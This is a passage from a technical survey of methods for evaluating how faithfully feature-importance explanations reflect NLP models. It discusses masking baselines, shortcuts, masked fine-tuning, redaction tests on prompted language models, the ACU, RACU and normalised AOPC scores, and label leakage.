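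RoBERTa's 41% on Anemia is the only single-text score above the baseline, which is 39%. Macro-F1 is very sensitive to a few correct predictions in a class that the model otherwise never predicts. About 450 of the 1,242 test records belong to the smaller class, and correctly identifying around ten of them would raise the score from 39% to 41%. A few records shorter than 512 tokens could have made that possible. Madsen and colleagues don't discuss the result, and it may have another cause.

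### Controls that would separate the cues

For a two-text task, four controls would show where a high fully masked score comes from:

| Control | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing |
| Length only | The number of tokens in each text |
| Secondary sequence only | The hypothesis or question, with the main text deleted |
| Both | The secondary sequence, plus one mask token for every token of the main text |

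The last control is the usual fully masked score. Subtracting the secondary-only score from it gives the contribution of the main text's length, and subtracting the length-only score gives the contribution of the secondary sequence's words. On SNLI, the first difference is about one point for RoBERTa. The second is probably much larger, since hypothesis length is a fairly weak cue, but confirming this would require running the length-only control. A single-text task needs only the first two controls.

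The tester should train a separate model for each control. For length, a simple classifier that receives the token counts as numbers needs less compute than a language model given rows of mask tokens, and is less likely to miss a weak pattern. If the language model truncates its input, this control is worth running twice, once on the full lengths to check whether the dataset has a length cue and once on the truncated lengths to check whether the model could have used it. Reporting log loss as well as accuracy or F1 would catch cues like the one in the 80% example.

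### Masked fine-tuning

In their 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues avoid the repeated retraining of Recursive ROAR by training a single model to handle every masking level. RoBERTa already knows the mask token from pretraining, which hides a small share of the words and asks the model to fill them in. But pretraining of this kind typically masks only 12–15% of the tokens, and fine-tuning on complete texts can make a model forget what the mask token means. Masked fine-tuning works like this:

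1. Take a batch of training examples and leave every other one unmasked.
2. For each of the remaining examples, pick a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%.
3. Mask each token with that probability.
4. Train on the whole batch with the correct labels.
5. After each pass through the training data, test the model on two copies of the validation set, one masked at random and one unmasked. At the end, keep the version that did best.

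Madsen and colleagues compared masked fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning and with masking every training example, using 16 datasets and two sizes of RoBERTa, with five runs each. On average, masked fine-tuning did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on complete texts, but it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa also sometimes failed to train properly on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. Masking every example lowered performance on complete texts and made failed runs common.

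Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below the majority-class baseline on fully masked texts because this kind of input was unfamiliar to them. The missing words cannot explain the low scores, since a model with no information could reach the baseline by always giving the most common answer. Both kinds of training with masks fixed the problem.

Surprisingly, training on unmasked texts often also worked when masked texts were used only in validation, to choose which version of the model to keep. This suggests that a model can still handle mask tokens at some points during ordinary fine-tuning, but that choosing a version by its performance on complete texts tends to miss those points.

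The majority-class baseline is too low a bar for most of these datasets, however. Madsen and colleagues again describe length as the only information left, but they mask only the first text of each pair, and 11 of the 16 datasets have pairs:

| Left visible at full masking | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Only the length of the text | SST-2, IMDB, Anemia, Diabetes, CoLA |
| The hypothesis or second sentence | SNLI, MNLI, CB, RTE |
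| The question | QNLI, BoolQ, bAbI-1, bAbI-2, bAbI-3 |
| The second of two possible paraphrases | MRPC, QQP |

A model that handles mask tokens properly should score about 70% on fully masked SNLI, so a score of 50% would suggest a problem even though it is well above the 34% baseline. On MNLI, such a model should score at least 55.5%, the accuracy of Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, compared with a majority-class baseline of about 35%.

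### Testing whether masked texts are in-distribution

We can use a baseline to check only the last point on the curve, where every token is masked. At 40% masking, for example, nobody knows what the right score is. Training a model on randomly masked texts also doesn't guarantee that it can handle texts where an importance measure was used to mask all the most informative words.

Madsen and colleagues therefore also looked at the model's internal activity, using a method called MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), which Matan and colleagues developed for images. It compares the numbers inside the network on a new text with those on validation texts masked in the same way as the training data:

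1. For each internal dimension of each layer, find the largest value across all tokens.
2. Check how unusual that value is compared with the validation texts. This gives a p-value, which is low if few validation texts had such an extreme value.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, then combine the layers by Fisher's method. This gives one p-value for the text.
4. Use Simes's method again to combine all the test texts into one p-value for the whole masked dataset.

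The combining steps are needed because a network has thousands of internal values and some will look extreme by chance. Simes's method sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position i by N/i, and takes the smallest result. For the two p-values 0.01 and 0.04, it gives 0.02.

Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for each importance measure and masking level and treated a p-value below 5% as a sign of out-of-distribution input. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. On BoolQ, which has about 7,500 training examples, models with ordinary fine-tuning also did fairly well. Madsen and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small for the model to forget the mask token completely.

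Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis is that the inputs are in-distribution, so a pass may only mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect a difference. The test also doesn't measure how good the model's answers are, so Madsen and colleagues recommend using it alongside ordinary performance scores.

The test is weakest at full masking, the level that matters most here. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, models with masked fine-tuning failed it at 100%. Madsen and colleagues put this down to a shortage of fully masked validation texts, and the arithmetic supports them. If the masking rate r is uniform between 0 and 1 and a text has T tokens, the chance that every token is masked is:

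∫₀¹ rᵀ dr = 1/(T + 1)

| Length of text | Chance of full masking |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens (average SST sentence) | 4.8% |
| 96 tokens (average bAbI-2 passage) | 1.0% |
| 181 tokens (average IMDB review) | 0.5% |
| 512 tokens (RoBERTa's limit) | 0.2% |

Only half of each training batch is masked, so the share of fully masked texts in training is half of this. For a dataset of long texts with 8,000 training examples, such as Diabetes, the model would see about eight fully masked texts per pass. Deliberately adding fully masked examples would be a simple fix for both the training and the test.

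Madsen and colleagues argue that the failures don't matter, because the models reach the majority-class baseline on fully masked text. That isn't very reassuring for bAbI-2, where the baseline is 19% and a confused model that always gave any one of the common answers would score nearly as much. It isn't very reassuring for balanced two-class datasets either, since always answering "positive" scores about the same as always answering "negative". It would be more convincing to show that the model's probabilities on fully masked texts match the actual label frequencies.

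### Scores below, at and above the baseline

When a model scores well below the majority-class baseline on fully masked text, the first cause to suspect is out-of-distribution input, which may also have affected earlier points on the curve. A shortfall of a few points can have a more harmless cause, such as a label that was the most common in training but not in the test set. The tester can check by counting the model's predictions. If nearly all of them are the most common training label, the model's behavior is reasonable.

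If no shortcut survives the masking, the model should score at the majority-class baseline. It can also score there if a surviving cue is too weak to change the predicted label, or if the class it defaults to happens to be the most common one. On an unbalanced dataset, a tester should look at the model's probabilities before ruling out a shortcut. In a two-text task where one text stays visible, a score at the baseline can even be too low, because the model should be able to use that text.

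If the model scores above the baseline by more than the variation between runs, the masked input still contains some cue. Label leakage can't be the cause, because the choice of which tokens to mask carries no information when all of them are masked. In a single-text task, the cue must be length or something the tester forgot to mask. In a two-text task, the most likely source is the secondary sequence, which the secondary-only control can confirm.

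These readings assume a model that has learned the dataset's labels through training. They need some changes for a model that only receives instructions.

### Redaction tests on prompted language models

Few testers have the resources to fine-tune a large language model repeatedly, and many such models are available only through an interface that returns text. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) replaced masked training with an instruction telling the model that a paragraph might contain words marked "[REDACTED]" and that it could answer "unknown".

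In this test, the model classifies a paragraph and explains its choice by listing the words needed to determine the answer. The researchers replace those words with "[REDACTED]" and ask the model to classify the paragraph again in a new chat, where it can't see its earlier answer. If it can no longer classify the paragraph, the explanation counts as faithful.

The study tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on IMDB (film reviews), RTE, bAbI-1 and MCTest (multiple-choice questions about stories). The results varied a lot. Word lists from the largest Llama 2 model were faithful on RTE and bAbI-1 but not on IMDB or MCTest. Mistral 7B was by far the best at identifying important words on IMDB.

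Their main results don't include a fully redacted control, and without one these differences are hard to interpret. The researchers redact only the main paragraph, so the hypothesis in RTE and the question and answer options in MCTest stay visible. Suppose a model still gives its original answer for 60% of the paragraphs when every word is redacted. Even an explanation that listed every word would then pass only 40% of the time. The same list would get a much higher score with a model that readily says "unknown".

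The models may well have differed in how readily they answered "unknown". Llama 2 and Mistral ran without a system prompt, but Falcon had its default one, which states that Falcon "will never decline to answer a question". That could make it less likely to answer "unknown". On IMDB and MCTest, Falcon 40B still did best when the models redacted the text themselves, so any effect wasn't decisive.

Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt barely changed accuracy on complete paragraphs. This result doesn't show whether the models can handle paragraphs with most of the text missing, which a fully redacted paragraph would test directly.

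When a model can answer "unknown", a score below the majority-class baseline is no longer a warning sign. A model that answered "unknown" to every fully redacted film review would have an accuracy of zero, even though "unknown" is the right answer each time. The useful measure is how often the model keeps the answer it gave to the unredacted review.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a similar test but removed the "unknown" option, so their models, two sizes of Tulu 2, had to choose one of the ordinary labels. An explanation counted as faithful if redacting the word it named changed the prediction. On SNLI, the researchers redacted a word of the premise, left the hypothesis visible, and asked for "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

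"Maybe" is the natural answer when part of the premise is missing. If it is also a model's default class, explanations of its "Maybe" predictions will nearly always fail the masking test. On balanced data, this could affect up to a third of the examples. The paper reports the accuracy of random guessing (33% on SNLI) but no control with every token redacted, so the size of this effect is unknown.

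Their data do give a different limit, on how often redacting a single word can change a prediction. To create training examples, Doi and colleagues redacted each word of a tweet in turn and picked the one that most reduced the model's confidence in its prediction. Because there are only two labels, positive and negative, redacting the picked word changes the prediction whenever redacting some single word would. On 1,000 tweets, it changed the smaller model's prediction 34.2% of the time, so no one-word explanations of those predictions could have scored higher.

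Before training, the smaller model's own choice of word scored 12.4% on the same tweets. After Doi and colleagues trained it on the best words, it scored 30.0% on a separate test set. That is close to the ceiling, though it looks poor on a scale from 0% to 100%. Training also changes the model, so the ceiling may have moved. A fully redacted control would provide the equivalent reference point for explanations of any length.

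A fully redacted control would also expose an easy way to cheat on the redaction test. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the original test doesn't limit how many words a model can redact, so a model can do well by redacting a lot of them. Madsen and colleagues had noted that redacting the entire paragraph would count as faithful, though they didn't see any model do it. The control gives the score this strategy would get, and a useful explanation should come close to that score with far fewer words redacted.

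Other recent tests hide tokens in different ways:

- *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes a test that stops the model from attending to the chosen tokens. It hides at most 20% of the context, so its curves end long before full masking.
- *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the most influential tokens with whitespace and measures the fall in accuracy and confidence. Unlike "[REDACTED]", a blank space doesn't tell the model that anything is missing.
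- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes random masking as a comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews and two other datasets. This controls for the general damage that masking does, but a random curve that stops early doesn't reveal where the floor is.

Large language models can also answer from what they remember from pretraining, which older classifiers mostly could not do. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes important sentences from the input and measures how much of the original output the model can still produce. Removal had a limited effect for every method tested, which the paper attributes to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory. Removing the whole input and keeping only the request would show how much of the output comes from memory, providing a baseline similar to the hypothesis-only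 baseline for SNLI.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so redaction isn't necessarily the reason an answer changes. Doi and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the model's most likely next token. Where that isn't possible, the tester can ask about the complete text several times and subtract the share of answers that change anyway from the share that change after redaction.

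Redaction can also improve explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and Guttag, 2026) removes the concepts that a model's explanation did not mention and asks the question again. The new answer can't depend on the removed concepts, and the method made explanations more faithful on two datasets. But the method can't remove hints in the question's wording or the model's tendency to give one particular answer. Asking each question again with every concept removed would show how often the model gives the same answer without them.

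## How do shortcuts distort a summary score of faithfulness?

A shortcut can lower or raise an importance measure's summary score, depending on how the tester calculates it. The raw area between the random curve and the measure's curve tends to shrink, because performance has less room to fall. Dividing the area by that room corrects for this, but also magnifies small differences and on some datasets produces scores of several hundred percent.

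### ACU and RACU

Madsen and colleagues introduced the relative score, RACU, in their paper on Recursive ROAR, and Madsen and colleagues reported the raw area, ACU, next to it in 2024. Let xᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, bᵢ the model's performance on the random curve at that step, and pᵢ its performance on the importance measure's curve. Write b_end for the fully masked score. Then:

ACU = Σ ½ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × [(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)]

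normaliser = Σ ½ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × [(bᵢ − b_end) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_end)]

RACU = ACU / normaliser

Since x runs from 0 to 1, ACU is the average distance between the two curves. An ACU of 5 points means performance is on average 5 points lower when the tester masks the highest-ranked tokens than when they mask random ones. The area between the curves counts as negative wherever the measure's curve is above the random curve.

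The normaliser is the average height of the random curve above the fully masked score. It is also the ACU of an imaginary explanation that brings the model down to the fully masked score as soon as masking begins. A little algebra gives another way to read the result:

RACU = 1 − (average height of the measure's curve above the fully masked score) / normaliser

Suppose the random curve is a straight line. If performance falls from 90% to 34%, the normaliser is half of 56 points, or 28. If it falls from 91% to 71%, roughly as it does for RoBERTa on SNLI with the hypothesis visible, the normaliser is half of 20 points, or 10. An ACU of 5 points gives a RACU of 18% in the first case and 50% in the second.

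In practice, an explanation that only removes information cannot quite reach a RACU of 100%. All curves start at the full-text score, so with masking steps of 10%, even a perfect explanation loses the area of half a step. If the random curve is a straight line, that explanation's RACU is 90%.

### The gradient measure on six datasets

The 2024 results for RoBERTa-base with masked fine-tuning show the same effect. Dividing ACU by RACU recovers the normaliser:

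| Dataset | ACU of the gradient measure | RACU | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 4.1 | 50.1% | 8 points |
| RTE | 9.4 | 73.9% | 13 points |
| SNLI | 8.9 | 62.2% | 14 points |
| bAbI-3 | 23.5 | 97.3% | 24 points |
| SST2 | 12.2 | 40.4% | 30 points |
| IMDB | 24.9 | 47.8% | 52 points |

The division is only approximate because the published scores are averages over five runs. But the other importance measures give nearly the same normalisers (12.7 to 12.9 points for RTE, for example).

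The gradient measure did better on SST2 than on SNLI when scored by ACU, but much better on SNLI when scored by RACU. Its ACU was six times as high on IMDB as on BoolQ, yet its RACU was slightly lower on IMDB.

Some of these differences in ACU come from the choice of metric. Madsen and colleagues score IMDB in macro-F1, where the majority-class baseline is 33%, and SST2 in accuracy, where it is about 50%. Performance on IMDB can therefore fall by 62 points, whereas it could fall by only about 45 if they used accuracy. RACU removes most of this difference because the metric affects the numerator and the denominator alike.

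### Why some normalisers are so small

A high fully masked score is only one possible reason for a small normaliser. The full-text score and the shape of the random curve matter too. The next table compares the normaliser with the total fall in performance, using the 71% from the earlier paper as SNLI's fully masked score and the majority-class baseline for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Total fall | Normaliser | Normaliser as a share of the fall |
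|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80% to 62% (18 points) | 8 points | 45% |
| RTE | 75% to 47% (28 points) | 13 points | 46% |
| SNLI | 91% to 71% (20 points) | 14 points | 72% |
| bAbI-3 | 90% to 18% (72 points) | 24 points | 34% |
| SST2 | 94% to 51% (43 points) | 30 points | 70% |
| IMDB | 95% to 33% (62 points) | 52 points | 84% |

If the random-masking curve were a straight line, the last column would show 50%. IMDB's curve stays high for much longer, probably because a long review has many words that reveal its verdict and random masking leaves some of them visible. In bAbI-3, the answer depends on a few words in three sentences, so random masking soon hides one of them and the curve drops early. Performance falls further on bAbI-3 than on IMDB, but bAbI-3's normaliser is less than half as large.

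SNLI is the clearest case of a shortcut. If its fully masked score were 34% and its random curve had the same shape, the normaliser would be about 41 points instead of 14. RTE's normaliser is small partly because the model gets only 75% of the complete examples right. For RTE and BoolQ, the visible second text may also raise the fully masked score above the majority-class baseline, which would make the fall in score smaller than the table shows.

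The shape of the random curve affects both scores. Suppose that performance falls by 40 points in total, and that masking tokens in the order given by a good measure causes the whole fall, in a straight line, by the time 20% of the tokens are masked. If the normaliser is 80% of the fall, the measure's ACU is 28 points and its RACU is 88%. If the normaliser is 40% of the fall, the same curve gives an ACU of 12 points and a RACU of 75%. RACU varies less, but it still depends on how quickly random masking lowers performance.

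### Scores above 100%

Madsen and colleagues designed RACU for absolute importance measures, which rank tokens by how strongly they affect the prediction in either direction. Signed measures separate tokens that support the correct label from tokens that count against it. In "The acting is great but the plot is slow", labelled positive, an absolute measure might rank both "great" and "slow" near the top, while a signed measure would put "great" first and "slow" last. Masking "great" first leaves "slow" visible, and the model may switch to "negative". Performance can therefore fall below the fully masked score, which makes RACU exceed 100%.

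The table compares the absolute and signed versions of leave-one-out. It also includes beam search, a signed measure that looks directly for the most damaging order for masking the tokens, keeping the ten best partial orders at each step.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, absolute | Leave-one-out, signed | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.2% | 323.1% | 261.4% |
| RTE | 73.2% | 344.8% | 399.7% |
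| SNLI | 73.6% | 186.6% | 205.2% |
| SST2 | 54.9% | 171.3% | 187.3% |
| IMDB | 39.8% | 130.7% | Too slow to run |

Beam search's score of 399.7% on RTE has a 95% confidence interval from about 310% to 510%. Its ACU is 51.3 points, with an interval of only about two points either way, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the normaliser. RTE has 277 test examples, and its normaliser is so small that a change of a few points alters the score substantially.

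An ACU of 51.3 with a normaliser of 12.8 also means the beam-search curve is on average 38.5 points below the fully masked score. If that score is around 50%, the model's average accuracy along the curve is less than 12%, far worse than guessing. Beam search is evidently steering the model towards the wrong label.

Shortcuts inflate signed scores by making the normaliser smaller and by raising the fully masked score, which leaves more room for a curve to fall below it. If a curve dropped to zero immediately, its RACU would be about 160% on IMDB and 600% on SNLI.

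Even the absolute versions of integrated gradients and input times gradient scored above 100% on bAbI-3, at 100.9% and 101.2%. With steps of 10% and such a steep random curve, an explanation that only removed information could reach at most about 85%. The scores are likely higher because hiding the sentence with a person's latest location leaves an earlier location visible, so the model confidently gives an outdated answer.

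Very large scores also dominate averages. On BoolQ and QNLI, the choice between ACU and RACU decides which measure comes out ahead:

| | Leave-one-out, ACU | Beam search, ACU | Leave-one-out, RACU | Beam search, RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 26.3 | 21.2 | 323.1% | 261.4% |
| QNLI | 46.1 | 55.7 | 147.7% | 178.4% |
| Average | 36.2 | 38.5 | 235.4% | 219.9% |

Beam search has the better average ACU and signed leave-one-out has the better average RACU, even though both averages score the same explanations. The ranking changes because BoolQ's much smaller normaliser gives it almost four times as much weight in RACU.

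### Small effects in the retraining results

The Recursive ROAR paper plots the masking curves, but the only summary score it gives is RACU, so readers have to estimate from the plots how many points of performance a score represents. These are its results for three of the four importance measures:

| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
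|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4% | 66.3% | 34.6% | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

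Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Their leading example of dependence on the model is SNLI, where integrated gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa. They also conclude that integrated gradients is often no better than the gradient, though it takes about 50 times as much computation.

Hiding the whole premise lowers the LSTM's performance by only 11 points, so the large gap between the two scores reflects a small difference in performance. If the random curve were straight, the normaliser would be 5.5 points. A score of −13.9% would then mean that the measure's curve was on average 0.8 points above the random curve, and attention's 36.5% would mean that its curve was on average two points below it. The intervals are narrow enough for these differences to be real, but a small systematic effect such as label leakage could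 account for a difference of 0.8 points.

The general conclusion holds without SNLI. On IMDB, where both models end up at the majority-class baseline, the gradient scored 3.1% for the LSTM and 25.4% for RoBERTa.

Madsen and colleagues concede that RACU breaks down as the normaliser approaches zero, but they expect a large confidence interval to reveal the problem. This works for RTE, but not for milder cases. RoBERTa's score of 56.7% on SNLI has an interval of about one point either way, despite the strong shortcut, because the shortcut has much the same effect in every run. BoolQ's normaliser is smaller than RTE's, yet the interval for signed leave-one-out on BoolQ is only about 15 points either way, perhaps because BoolQ has 3,270 test examples.

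An interval can also be wide for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, integrated gradients scores −27.9%, with an interval from about −77% to −10%. RoBERTa's fully masked score on this dataset is close to the majority-class baseline, but its performance on complete texts varied a lot between runs.

RACU scores are mostly higher in the 2024 paper than in the earlier one. The gradient's score rose from 25.4% to 47.8% on IMDB and from 50.7% to 62.2% on SNLI. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because label leakage affects the retraining method and the models differ. The random curves also differ, and the earlier paper doesn't report ACUs, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the explanations and how much from the normaliser.

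### When dividing helps

The argument for RACU is that an explanation should be judged only on the performance that masking can remove. On SNLI, even an importance measure that ranks premise words perfectly can't stop the model from using the hypothesis, so a low ACU would penalise the measure for a feature of the dataset. Madsen and colleagues also argue that raw areas from different models aren't comparable, because the models' performance differs.

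ACU keeps the size of the effect visible, which matters even when comparing models. On RTE, the gradient's ACU fell from 9.4 points for RoBERTa-base to 7.1 for RoBERTa-large, while its RACU fell by almost half, from 73.9% to 38.8%. The larger model gets 83% of the complete examples right instead of 75%, which raises RACU's normaliser from 13 to about 18 points and accounts for more than half of the apparent decline in faithfulness.

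The choice between RACU and ACU hardly matters when ranking several measures on one model and one dataset, because the measures all share the same normaliser. For broader comparisons, RACU is a better starting point for absolute measures, but only if the tester reports the normaliser next to it. Readers can then see that a ten-point difference in RACU represents 0.8 points of performance on BoolQ and 5.2 on IMDB. ACU suits signed measures better, because 100% is not a meaningful limit for them.

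Many recent evaluations still use raw areas. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) in the standard way, as the average fall in the model's output over all masking steps. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, also reports the area between two curves, one with the most important features removed first and the other with the least important removed first. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* uses a similar difference, divided by the largest share of tokens masked (20%). This adjusts for the length of the test but not for how far performance can fall.

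### Normalising by an empty input

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same problem as ACU, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, proposed a similar solution. They measure how much confidence the model loses when it sees an empty input, and call this the null difference:

null difference = confidence on the full text − confidence on an empty input

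normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (loss of confidence with only the selected words) / null difference

A higher score is better for both. The method fixes the earlier problem with the sentiment model that falls back on "negative". Perfect explanations of a negative and a positive review had comprehensiveness scores of 0.15 and 0.75. The null differences are the same two values, so both explanations now score 1.

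Carton and colleagues tested human explanations. In a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, annotators highlighted nothing in a harmless comment that ended "have a good one". Before normalisation, this empty explanation had a sufficiency of 0.971, where 1 is best, because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. After normalisation, its sufficiency is zero.

Normalising also helped explain differences between classes. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, explanations of "refutes" were more comprehensive than explanations of "supports" before normalising. The gap mostly disappeared afterwards, so the model's default class was probably responsible. The gaps remained on a set of film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset.

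The normalised score is again unstable because its denominator, the null difference, is small. For the harmless comment, the null difference is only 0.029, so a change of 0.01 in the model's confidence would move the score by 34 percentage points. Carton and colleagues found the same problem with a simple logistic regression model on SST. Its confidence was often between 0.5 and 0.7, which made the null differences small and the normalised scores very high. They limit all scores to between 0 and 1, which prevents results like 399.7% but also hides whether masking removed the evidence or pushed the model towards another label.

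The result also depends on what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete tokens, and in two-text tasks they join the texts and can delete from both. Their empty input therefore contains neither the hypothesis nor any information about length, so performance from those shortcuts counts as removable. Madsen and colleagues keep the hypothesis and one mask token for every hidden word, so performance from the same shortcuts counts towards the floor. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopts the normalised scores but uses a sequence of zeros as the empty input. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter (2026) points out that, for medical images, different baselines and replacement values can produce different outcomes.

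### Normalising by the best and worst order

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, argue that even a perfect explanation can get different scores on different models. They illustrate this with two invented models that each add up the weights of four features, all present. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the features in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model, which spreads its weight more evenly, and 0.90 for the second, which relies mainly on one feature.

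RACU doesn't solve this problem. Both models fall from 1 to 0, and their random curves are identical straight lines, so they have the same normaliser. With the perfect orders, RACU is 25% for the model with spread-out weights and 55% for the other. RACU can therefore be low because the evidence is spread over many words, even when the explanation is perfect and the dataset has no shortcut.

Edin and colleagues instead search for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest possible AOPC for each model and input:

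normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both perfect explanations then score 100%. Signed measures can't exceed 100% either, because the search for the highest AOPC includes masking orders that push the model towards the wrong label.

Edin and colleagues tested 12 language models on five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) was typically about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They found 11 studies in leading venues that compared AOPC scores across models without normalising them.

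Normalising changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of importance measures. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalising with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, a set of news articles, the correlation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for importance measures. On SNLI, it was 0.71 for models and 0.81 for importance measures.

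Trying every order is practical only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues usually approximate the limits with beam search. With five candidate orders at a time, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor. On AG-News, the limits stabilised only with 1,000 candidates. The denominator can also become very small, because a strong enough shortcut would leave the highest and lowest possible scores close together.

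The results of Madsen and colleagues allow a rough version of this check, because beam search and signed leave-one-out approximate the most damaging order. The last column below divides the gradient's ACU by the highest ACU that any measure achieved on the same dataset:

| Dataset | RACU of the gradient measure | ACU as a share of the highest ACU |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50.1% | 16% |
| MRPC | 36.8% | 17% |
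| RTE | 73.9% | 18% |
| MNLI | 49.6% | 22% |
| SST2 | 40.4% | 22% |
| QNLI | 40.8% | 23% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 30% |

The shares are low because the gradient is an absolute measure and the best results come from signed ones, but this applies to every dataset. RTE has the highest RACU of the seven and one of the lowest shares, so its small normaliser probably made the gradient look better than it was. SNLI has a high RACU and the highest share. The gradient seems to have been relatively good at finding the premise words that mattered there, and the low ACU mainly reflects how well the model could still predict the label from the hypothesis.

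## Can the choice of masked tokens reveal the label?

The choice of masked tokens can reveal the label, a problem called label leakage, if the tester uses the correct label to decide which tokens to hide. A word may then disappear from positive reviews but stay visible in negative ones, and a model that trains on the masked reviews can learn this pattern. The test creates this leakage, whereas shortcuts such as a predictive hypothesis or an unusual text length are already in the dataset. Leakage affects only the importance measure's curve, because random masking ignores the label.

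### Masking "and" in positive reviews only

Madsen and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment about film reviews, in which the word "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| | Contains "and" | Doesn't contain "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 600 | 400 |
| Negative reviews | 400 | 600 |

A model given only this word should predict "positive" if the word is "and" and "negative" otherwise. It gets 1,200 of the 2,000 reviews right, or 60%.

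Suppose an importance measure ranks "and" first when it explains the label "positive", but ranks some other word first when it explains "negative". The tester masks the top word in every review, so "and" disappears from the 600 positive reviews that contained it and remains only in the 400 negative ones. A retrained model can label those 400 reviews negative and the other 1,600 positive. Since 1,000 of the 1,600 are positive, its accuracy is 70%, ten points higher than before masking.

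The leak is larger if the model can tell from the context that a mask token replaced "and", as in "funny ■ moving". It can then also identify the 600 positive reviews that contained the word. If it answers "negative" for the remaining 1,000, its accuracy is 80%.

Recursive ROAR can partly fix this problem. The retrained model uses "and" as a sign of a negative review, so a faithful measure should now rank it first in those reviews, and the tester will mask it in the next round. Plain ROAR keeps the original ranking, so "and" may stay unmasked for many more steps. But Madsen and colleagues caution that a measure won't necessarily rank "and" first in every negative review, and that masking 10% of the tokens at a time can create new leaks through other words.

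They explain the correct label because explaining the predicted label would make the faithfulness score depend on how accurate the model is. For example, if a model wrongly classifies a review as positive, hiding the words that led to the mistake may correct it. They acknowledge that people who use explanations in practice don't know the correct label, and that papers rarely document which label they explained.

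### Where the curves rise

Hiding information shouldn't improve performance, so if performance rises by more than chance variation as tokens are masked, this suggests that the choice of masked tokens leaks the label. With Recursive ROAR, RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were hidden. When Madsen and colleagues used integrated gradients to mask one token per round, performance on the same dataset rose after only two tokens. They also report leakage under Recursive ROAR for the LSTM on bAbI, and under plain ROAR for RoBERTa on bAbI and the LSTM on SNLI.

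Madsen and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that most of these cases come from bAbI, which is artificial. However, a curve rises only if the leak adds more than the masking removes. If hiding the words lowers performance by five points and the leak raises it by three, the curve falls by two points and looks normal. Leakage could therefore be common in real datasets without producing many rises.

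### Predicting the label from the mask alone

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied the same problem in images. They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning which of two equally common labels is correct is worth one bit. Let C be the label, M the mask (the list of hidden positions) and x′ the masked input. Then:

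I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information about the label in the masked input, which limits how well a retrained model can do. The terms on the right are:

- Feature information, I(C; x′ | M), is what the masked input adds for someone who already knows which positions are hidden. This is what the test should measure.
- Mask information, I(C; M), is what the hidden positions reveal by themselves.
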